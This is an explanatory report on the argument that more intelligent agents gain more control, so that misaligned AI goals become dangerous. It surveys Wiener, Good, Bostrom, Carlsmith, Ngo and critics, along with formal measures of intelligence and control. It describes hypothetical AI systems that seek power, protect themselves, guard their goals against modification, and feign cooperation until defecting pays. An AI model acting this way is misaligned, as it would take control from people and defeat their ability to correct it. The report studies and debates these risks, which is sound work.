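# Does greater intelligence give an agent greater control, and why would that make misaligned goals dangerous?

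## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Many researchers who think advanced AI is dangerous rely on the same argument about intelligence and control. It concerns a future AI system that has the wrong goals and is much better than people at achieving its goals. Such a system could cause harm without being malicious or malfunctioning, because it would pursue the wrong goals effectively. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have made versions of this argument since 1960, and it now underlies much of the public dispute over "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every cognitive task.

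The argument is that a more intelligent agent is better at steering events toward its goals, but intelligence does not by itself make those goals good for people. So if people build an agent much more intelligent than themselves, and its goals conflict with theirs, the agent will tend to achieve its goals and people will be harmed as a result.

### The terms

Suppose a furniture maker hands its purchasing to an AI system. The system reads stock levels and sales forecasts, asks suppliers for quotes, haggles by email, places orders and pays invoices. The owner has told it to keep the average price per part as low as possible.

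This system is an *agent*, meaning that it observes its surroundings and chooses actions that tend to bring about some outcomes rather than others. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), a wiki page that sets out the argument step by step, uses "goal-directed" in a similarly weak sense, which covers humans even though their preferences are often inconsistent. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Saying that the purchasing system prefers cheap screws describes a pattern in its choices and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Its *goals* are the outcomes those choices tend to bring about. A final goal, here a low price per part, is one the agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, such as staying on good terms with a timber merchant, is one it pursues because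 it helps achieve another goal.

The *environment* is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect or that affects its success, including suppliers, the bank, the warehouse and the owner. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, discussing his report *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), points out that a standard formal definition of intelligence counts even the agent's body as part of the environment, so the agent itself only sends instructions. Under that definition, a stronger body or a company credit card does not make an agent more intelligent.

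*Intelligence* here means skill at achieving goals across a wide range of environments. *Control* is the degree to which an agent's choices determine which outcomes occur. *Access* is the set of actions open to the agent through its tools, permissions, money and physical reach, however well it chooses among them. If the owner raises the card limit from $5,000 to $500,000, the purchasing system gains access and very likely control, but no intelligence. If the owner instead keeps the limit and installs a better negotiator, the system becomes more intelligent with the same access. A large part of the argument concerns whether its control would then increase too, and by how much.

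A *misaligned goal* is one whose pursuit leads to outcomes that people, on reflection, would not want. The owner's instruction sounds sensible, but it is such a goal. Price per part is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner cares about, which is a financially sound business that makes good chairs. The lowest price per screw may require buying forty years' supply. The cheapest varnish may come from a firm that dumps its solvents into a river.

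### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. **Competence.** A more intelligent agent is better at bringing about the outcomes it prefers.
2. **Reach.** In the actual world this skill becomes control over resources and events that people depend on.
3. **Mismatch.** The agent's goals may differ from human values, and greater intelligence does not by itself correct them.
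4. **Cost.** Effective pursuit of a misaligned goal harms people, through neglect of what they value or through taking control from them.
5. **No remedy.** People could not stop or correct the agent in time.

The conclusion is that an agent much more intelligent than people would, if its goals were misaligned, achieve those goals at human expense, and that building one is therefore dangerous. This claim is conditional and leaves open whether or when anyone will build such an agent. Because the third premise contains the word "may", the conclusion is that there is a risk, and its size depends on how often goals go wrong. AI Impacts states an assumption that other versions often leave implicit, which is that nobody takes special measures against the danger. The argument is meant to help people decide whether to take such measures.

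All five premises are necessary, as the purchasing system shows. If competence fails, a smarter system with the wrong goal does no more damage than a less intelligent one, and the owner has an ordinary software problem. If competence holds but reach fails, the system finds excellent purchasing strategies that change little, because its suppliers sell from fixed price lists and the bank caps every payment. A chess program is limited in the same way, since it can beat every human player but controls nothing beyond the board.

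If the system's goals match its owner's, its ability to achieve them is good for the owner. Whether it is good for other people depends on the owner, so a worry remains about the people who command such a system rather than about the system itself.

The cost premise, which connects the difference in goals to a loss that people care about, is easier to overlook because "different goals" already sounds harmful. The argument needs this premise because some differences are harmless. A purchasing system might order in round numbers, or favour suppliers early in the alphabet, without leaving anyone appreciably worse off. If only the last premise fails, the system does order the forty years' supply of screws, but the owner sees the invoice on Monday, cancels the order and rewrites the instruction. Every technology produces expensive mistakes of this kind. The argument is meant to establish something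 worse, where the owner cancels too late or the agent prevents the cancellation.

### From Wiener to the "second species"

Most of these parts already appear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that it must therefore always remain subject to them. He pointed to the checkers programs of his day, which learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

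Wiener worried that a machine may act faster than its operators can understand what it is doing, so that they learn when to switch it off only after the harm is done, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. He also worried about the purposes people give machines. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, which resembles the furniture maker's screws, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns to fight from war games wins on points, but the nation does not survive. Wiener thus described the mismatch between a machine's purpose and what people want, and much of the reason they might be unable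 to correct it. He thought the brain would stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This was a reason to expect a very wide gap in ability, whereas Wiener had mostly described a gap in speed. Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He raised the danger as a condition, in a passage that Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* later made familiar. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell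 us how to keep it under control".

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that choosing a harmless purpose, the remedy a reader might take from Wiener, is not enough. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) held that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. This supports the fourth premise by giving a reason why even a harmless goal could leave people worse off.

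Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) put the argument into the form that philosophers now discuss. It separates two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on Omohundro, holds that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, though filing them serves many human ends. He also described an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Such an agent might cooperate with people while cooperation yields more digits, then destroy them once it expects to calculate more digits by doing so. Its earlier cooperation would therefore be poor evidence of how it would act later.

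Two years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added the possibility that the first superintelligence gains a lead too large for anyone to oppose. He also compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took up the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019) and named it the "gorilla problem". A book review from the Cato Institute quotes his definition: the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" among machines of substantially greater intelligence. Russell added a question about who is in control more than a new premise. Gorillas no longer decide what happens to them, even though no one planned to harm them.

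Ngo's "second species" argument restates this for machine learning, in which engineers train systems on data and reward instead of writing out their behaviour. Ngo defends four claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; that these will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals; that the goals will be misaligned; and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. He hedges each claim, and sees a "significant chance" of all this unless there is a concerted effort to prevent it. The five premises above assume an agent, but Ngo's second claim treats it as an open question whether training will produce one and how broad its goals would be. In Wiener's factory, the mismatch arises because the owner writes down the wrong purpose. Ngo thinks the training objective is better understood as a tool that shapes an agent's motivations than as a statement of them,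 so an agent could end up with a goal that nobody wrote down.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the version that other writers most often analyse premise by premise. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) narrows the argument to one route, in which AI systems seek power over people because power serves their objectives, and covers only the period up to 2070. The table matches his premises to the five used here.

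| Carlsmith's premise | Nearest premise here | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can affordably build systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, make plans, and understand what power would bring | Competence and reach | Carlsmith builds both into his description of the system; the date has no counterpart |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | None | The five premises begin once the agent exists |
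| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would, yet look attractive to deploy | Mismatch | Carlsmith compares difficulties; the mismatch premise says only that goals may differ |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, to the tune of more than $1 trillion in damage | Cost | The cost premise also covers harm through neglect |
| 5. This scales until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | No remedy, with reach | Carlsmith requires a permanent and nearly total loss |
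| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Cost | Carlsmith makes the value judgement a separate step |

Carlsmith also uses "intelligence" differently from this report. He means a loose cluster of cognitive abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating, and expressly sets aside the broader sense of "achieving objectives". In his usage, the competence premise is a factual claim about what those abilities can do. Under this report's definition, the premise is close to a truism, and the claim that needs evidence is the one about reach.

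Carlsmith's other innovation was to assign each premise a probability, conditional on the earlier ones being true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true, which can be low even when each premise is likely. If each premise had a probability of 80%, for instance, the chance would be about 26%. Carlsmith's own estimate was roughly 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called the figure highly unstable and said he mainly hoped to make the disagreement more productive.

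### Defenders and critics in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies these risks, state their conclusion without such hesitation in the title of their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book mostly added confidence and a wider audience to familiar reasoning. In a 2024 passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Yudkowsky had already described the danger as AI that "predicts correctly and steers successfully" toward outcomes people do not want, rather than AI that tries to help and blunders. Their MIRI colleague Aaron Scher told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong".

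Other defenders give probabilities. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, CBS News (2026) collected some of the reactions. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, put the probability of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%", assuming a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. The two estimates are compatible, because Tegmark's depends on that assumption and people could lose control without dying.

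Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that AI companies cannot align or control their current systems and that later ones will be smarter and harder to understand. He added that if the companies did succeed, the few people whom the systems obeyed would hold an extreme concentration of power. This second danger does not depend on the systems having misaligned goals.

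Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, shares a version of that second worry and rejects the first. TVW reports his view that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, and quotes him as saying "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". He explained his reasons more fully in an earlier podcast interview, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks that argument into its premises. LeCun expected that a manipulative AI would have to get past its target's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart. He also expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. Both points count against "no remedy", and the second would also limit how much control any single agent could gain.

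Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object mainly to the same two premises. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades while people keep control, and they doubt that cognitive skill converts readily into power. CBS News reported doubts about how close AI is to human ability from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who says that present systems are nowhere near general human ability, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who puts human-level AI years or decades away. All five premises could hold even if both are right, because the argument sets no date.

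To find the source of such disagreements, Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract each speaker's premises from hundreds of Lex Fridman podcast interviews. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two camps disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pessimists, disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people would get a second chance after a failure, but they agree about the present state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

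## Is greater control part of what intelligence means?

Anyone who defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals has already accepted most of the competence premise, and AI researchers often define it that way. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, collected 71 definitions of intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky found little use in the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists because he thought they took human faculties for granted. He preferred some of the 18 from AI researchers, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources to achieve goals.

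A definition can't show that anything will happen in the world, though. Formal definitions are still useful because a reader can check exactly how much control follows from them, and under what conditions.

### Reward in every possible environment

The best-known formal definition of intelligence comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). In its set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always aims to collect reward, but what earns reward varies between environments, so the set-up can represent goals such as winning a game, solving a puzzle or buying screws cheaply.

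One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins each round and the player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses "one" wins half the rounds, and a cleverer player can't do better. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, guessing "one" wins only 18% of rounds, while a player who notices the bias and switches to "two" wins 81%. Intelligence helps in the second game because there is a bias to learn.

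Legg and Hutter score an agent by adding up its performance in every environment that a computer program could describe:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
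- $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.
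- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. An agent that follows this principle should do well on average under their weighting.

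An agent can score higher on average and still do worse in a particular environment. Suppose there are only two environments, which take 3 and 10 bits to describe and so have weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B's is 0.5 and 1.0. A's score is about 0.113 and B's is about 0.063, so A is the more intelligent agent, even though B's expected reward in the second environment is five times A's.

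Legg and Hutter accepted that a more intelligent agent can sometimes do worse than a less intelligent one. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player gets the note for a "yes" and loses it for a "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is answering "yes" every time, but the questioner intends to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A player who hasn't spotted the pattern, for lack of intelligence, might answer "no" and live. On Legg and Hutter's account, intelligence depends on choosing the actions that one would expect to work, given what one could know.

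The actual world is also a single environment, and presumably a very complicated one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes its own way of comparing agents, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A high score therefore guarantees very little about success in the actual world. We can reasonably expect an agent that exploits every simple pattern to do well with complicated ones too, but the definition doesn't include that assumption.

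A stronger guarantee holds for AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It converges to the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Nobody can build AIXI or compute an agent's exact score, because both would require computing Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do.

The score also depends on the programming language (the "reference machine") used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter replied that changing the machine lengthens any program by at most the length of a translator, which is small for reasonable machines. But even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which may be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

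Even so, the measure makes the distinction between access and intelligence precise. The furniture maker's company card is part of $\mu$ and the purchasing system's way of choosing is part of $\pi$, so comparing two agents in the same environment holds access fixed. The measure also separates intelligence from success in a single domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because that program can learn a little about almost anything.

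### Counting control in bits

Legg and Hutter's score rates an agent across all environments. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes "optimization power" as a measure of how much an agent has achieved in one case. The calculation uses the agent's ranking of the possible outcomes and how likely each would be without any optimization. One adds up the probabilities of all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one that occurred, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum's reciprocal.

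Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent reliably gets one of the four it likes best, with no preference among those four. A random draw would do as well 4 times in 1,024, so the agent has exerted

$$\log_2\left(\frac{1024}{4}\right) = \log_2 256 = 8 \text{ bits}.$$

With each additional bit, an agent hits a target half the size. An agent with 20 bits hits a target that random tries would hit about once in a million.

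If an agent has only a switch that selects between two equally likely outcomes, it exerts $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit by getting the one it prefers, and greater intelligence can't raise that figure. The agent's preference ranking also limits the figure. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI that wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a structure around the sun to power an endless search for evidence that it was tricked. By Yudkowsky's measure, this AI has exerted at most about 1 bit, although its effect on everyone else is enormous. The measure counts success at what the agent cares about and ignores side effects, so a low figure doesn't mean other people are safe.

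Results also depend on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If the four best outcomes in the example would have come about half the time anyway, the agent gets credit for 1 bit instead of 8. Anyone who estimates an AI's influence from an improbable outcome also has to ask how likely that outcome was without the AI.

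Optimization power measures control, which makes it a poor measure of intelligence. Another reader imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, without being any cleverer than before. Conversely, a brilliant AI on a computer with no outside connection exerts no optimization power over the world. Yudkowsky's answer was to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". According to a summary of his post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, this means dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the optimization that went into building the system. This removes the idiot's advantage by counting the bank account among his resources. Dividing works only if time, money and computing power can be put on a common scale. On this definition, greater intelligence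 means getting more control from the same resources.

### What an agent could do if it chose perfectly

A third measure isolates the resources. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the amount of influence that an agent's situation offers it, whatever its goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one, even if they don't plan to open a bottle, because it keeps an option open. The same measure can apply to money in a bank account, rank in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

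Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, the quantity engineers use for the most information a telephone line can carry. Here the "line" runs from the agent's actions to what it later observes. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, write it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O_\tau \mid S_0 = s_0).$$

The condition $S_0 = s_0$ fixes the starting state, $A$ is the sequence of actions, and $O_\tau$ is what the agent's sensors register $\tau$ steps later. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later observation. The maximum is taken over every possible way $p(a)$ of choosing the actions.

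If the purchasing system can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable results, say a delivery from any of eight suppliers, its empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the owner approves only two suppliers, it falls to 1 bit, and if the bank blocks every payment so that nothing the system does has an effect, it is zero. Installing a better negotiator changes none of these figures, provided that the available actions and their effects stay the same, because the formula already assumes the best possible choice among them. As Takahashi and Hayashi point out, empowerment belongs to the connection between an agent and its surroundings, and is not meant to score the program that makes the decisions. In this report's vocabulary it measures access. (POWER, a related measure that averages over goals, belongs to the argument about power-seeking.)

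Skill still affects how much of that access an agent can use. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the owner raises the card limit without telling the purchasing system, only the system's objective empowerment rises. A system that can work out the new limit for itself can then use control that a less intelligent one would miss.

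The choice of time horizon matters even more. Over one hour, the purchasing system can only place orders, but over a year its emails might also persuade people to do other things, such as raise the limit. Access over a long period therefore includes means that the agent would first have to acquire, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to find the sequence of actions needed to acquire them. So intelligence and access are distinct at any moment but can affect each other over time, and how strongly they do so is an empirical question.

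### What a bit of information can buy

Skill may work partly through knowledge, and in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved an upper limit on how much control a given amount of knowledge can provide. They measured control as a reduction in entropy, which is uncertainty about a system's state. A system equally likely to be in any of eight states has 3 bits of entropy, and a controller that forces it into one known state removes all three.

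They compared two ways of acting. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller first gathers information about the system, as a thermostat does. Their result is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the entropy a controller removes when it can look, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most that any controller could remove without looking, and $I(X;C)$ is the information that the controller $C$ has about the state $X$. Each bit of information thus buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

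In the simplest case, a light switch hidden in a box is equally likely to be on or off, and a person can only flip it or leave it. Flipping it without looking leaves the uncertainty about its position (its entropy) at 1 bit. Someone who looks first can make sure it ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy.

This limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because its baseline is generous. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, defines $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ as the best that blind control could achieve from *any* initial distribution of states, including ones much more favourable than the one the controller actually faces.

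Suppose a machine has about a million ($2^{20}$) equally likely settings and two levers. One lever returns the whole machine, levers included, to its factory state, and the other does nothing, but nobody knows which is which. The uncertainty is 20 bits for the settings and 1 for the levers. Pulling a lever blindly works half the time and removes about 10 bits on average, while somebody who learns which lever works can remove all 21. That one bit of information improves the result by about 11 bits, yet the bound still holds, because a blind pull could remove 20 bits if the lever pulled were certain to be the working one, and the bit of information raises the limit to 21. Adding more settings increases the gain without limit. dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, reached a similar conclusion for optimization power, that one bit of observation can unlock "arbitrarily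 many" bits.

So the theorem proves that an agent needs information to achieve more control than the best blind action gives, however clever the agent is. It doesn't establish how much information a more intelligent agent would obtain, or whether it would use that information well. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates the bound for a single closed-loop action, whereas an agent in the world acts repeatedly and keeps learning. Entropy reduction also doesn't measure whether an agent gets what it prefers, since forcing a system into the worst possible state removes as much entropy as forcing it into the best.

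### Predicting and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares include both knowledge and control in their definition of intelligence. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, they define intelligence by the work it does, as a physicist might define an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles are very different inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Likewise, an intelligent system is anything that does the work of prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome). The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate. They add that good predictors tend to agree, while good steerers may steer toward entirely different outcomes, which bears on the mismatch premise.

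*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that this definition assumes what the book has to prove. In its view, understanding and acting are different capacities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. If intelligence includes steering by definition, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world, which turns a hypothesis about how certain machines might behave into a tautology.

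Yudkowsky and Soares's partial answer is that predicting well requires some steering. Someone who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, then change the plan halfway through because it needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a choice of means to an end. The review replies that this shows only that a system unable to act will make worse predictions in some areas. A weather model that can run experiments may be more accurate than one that can't, but it still doesn't control the weather.

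The reply is right about the weather, because controlling it requires a way to move a great deal of air and water, which a forecast does not provide. The reply is weaker against the idea that advanced predictors will turn out to be agents, because the planning needed to run experiments is also useful for other things. The review's description of language models as prediction without steering is also out of date for many current systems, which developers now train with rewards to carry out long tasks using software tools.

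In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved two theorems that support the connection in the opposite direction, from steering to prediction. If an agent keeps making nearly the best possible decision as its environment changes in many different ways, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, a map of which things affect which. If the agent always makes the best possible decision, the reconstruction is exact. The theorems hold for almost all environments in which the best decision varies with circumstances and the agent's decision affects its payoff directly, without altering the other variables the payoff depends on. They also assume that the agent knows how the environment has changed.

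That last assumption excludes most long-term planning, which Richens and colleagues took up in 2025. Their agent can see the full state of an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. It can pursue goals made up of many steps, and it achieves each with nearly the highest possible probability. To infer an action's success rate from the agent's behaviour, one offers it a choice between two goals, such as having the action succeed at most 60 times in 100 tries or more than 60 times. The agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second goal to the first when the threshold is raised to about 70, its choices imply a success rate of about 70%. Repeating this for every action recovers a predictive model of the whole environment. The model must be more accurate the longer the agent's goals are and the better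 it is at achieving them. This conclusion does not follow for an agent that can manage only single-step goals.

These are idealized conditions, and no real agent sees everything or performs almost perfectly at every goal. Still, they make it hard to imagine a machine that steers well across many tasks without a good model of its surroundings. They do not show that a machine with a good model will steer, so the reviewer's example of the economist still stands.

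### How much the premise can establish

Under this report's definition of intelligence, the competence premise is close to true by definition, provided that the advantage is understood to hold on average and only where the available actions allow it. If "intelligence" means only predictive ability, the premise needs evidence that better prediction brings success. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six common definitions and favours predictive ability as a starting point, but criticises it for not explaining how prediction leads to benefit. He therefore adds the ability to gain from one's predictions to the definition.

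Someone who calls an AI superintelligent because of its exam results or forecasts can't conclude that it must be superb at achieving its goals just because that is what "intelligent" means. That changes the definition halfway through the argument. The conclusion doesn't follow unless somebody has shown that the first kind of ability brings the second.

A critic can therefore accept the competence premise and concede little, since the serious disagreement is about how much control greater intelligence adds. In the game with fair coins, a player who always guesses "one" does as well as any player could, however intelligent. With biased coins, a more observant player wins more than four times as often. Whether markets, laboratories and governments are more like the first game or the second is an empirical question that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

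## What evidence shows that more intelligence brings more control?

The ideal test of the premise that more intelligence brings more control would raise an agent's intelligence, keep its access the same, and measure how much more control it gained. Nobody has run that test with the kind of intelligence gap the argument is about. The nearest substitutes compare humans with other apes, people with other people, a chess program with grandmasters, and newer AI models with older ones. Something besides intelligence also differs in each comparison, and what we can conclude depends on what that other difference is.

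### Humans and other apes

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, which survive largely where people have left them forest. This is the one known case of a very large gap in general intelligence, and the gap in control is also very large. Bostrom and Russell made a similar comparison using gorillas, and Yudkowsky and Soares titled the first chapter of their book *Humanity's Special Power*.

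The two species have roughly the same body plan, but they differ in much more than problem-solving ability. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that humans owe their dominance mainly to culture, the stock of tools, techniques and customs that each generation inherits and adds to. He pointed to European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and turned to nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people ate there. Nardoo is toxic unless it is prepared in a particular way, and the explorers, though presumably no less intelligent than the people around them, didn't know all the steps.

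People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time they had no farms, cities or metal tools. Human control over the environment then grew enormously without any comparable growth in brain size. Henrich also drew on a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same set of puzzles to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from other people.

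Intelligence still matters. Chimpanzees pass on some customs, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these hardly build up from one generation to the next. Human minds must have something that lets culture accumulate, and the ability to learn from others is part of intelligence under this report's definition because it helps with almost any goal. But given Henrich's objection, comparing humans with apes provides little evidence about what one brilliant agent could do alone, because the humans in the comparison are billions of cooperating people who have inherited thousands of years of discoveries.

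Defenders of the argument reply that an AI system would not be alone in this sense. Developers already train language models on much of what people have written. Ngo's 2020 report lists copying and cultural learning among the ways AI systems could go well beyond a single human-level mind. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model and share what one copy learns with the rest through notes or further training, while a human expert needs years to teach a single apprentice. If Henrich is right about the sources of human power, AI systems could have many of them too.

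The reply answers the objection, but it doesn't restore the original comparison. When humans pulled ahead of the other apes, no other species had an accumulating culture of its own. An AI system that reads everything people have written gains knowledge that people already use, so reading it gives the system no lead over humanity as a whole. To get as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees, AI systems would have to use that knowledge much better or add to it much faster, and how fast anyone can add to it depends partly on how quickly experiments can be done. Much of human culture also consists of factories, laws and bank accounts, which this report calls access. People hold these, and a system doesn't acquire them by reading.

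### Test scores and earnings

Comparisons between people remove most of these differences, because the people in a typical study belong to one species and often to one society. In these studies, "intelligence" means a score on tests of reasoning, vocabulary and similar skills, which is a narrower sense than elsewhere in this report. The studies usually use income or occupation as a rough measure of control. A judge may have more influence than a much richer dentist, and someone who doesn't want money may achieve all their goals without earning much.

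*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined the results of longitudinal studies, which test people's intelligence first and record how they fare years later, so a good job can't have caused a high score. According to RIOT IQ (2026), a company that offers intelligence tests, the correlation between intelligence and income was 0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with occupational status was higher, at a little over 0.4. Strenze called intelligence a powerful predictor of success, but on the whole not an overwhelmingly better one than parents' social position or school grades.

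A correlation of 0.23 means that differences in test scores account for about 5% of the variation in income. If both follow a bell curve, about 68% of people who score two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2%) would earn more than the average person, compared with 50% if scores and income were unrelated. That is a real advantage, but many people with average scores would still earn more than people in this group.

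Family background could explain part of this modest link, since well-off parents may help their children with both tests and careers. Researchers can check this by comparing siblings, who share a family. *More than general intelligence*, a study of ability and occupation, cites several within-family comparisons as evidence that general intelligence causally affects socioeconomic status. It also finds that people sort into occupations by general intelligence more strongly than by any specific ability.

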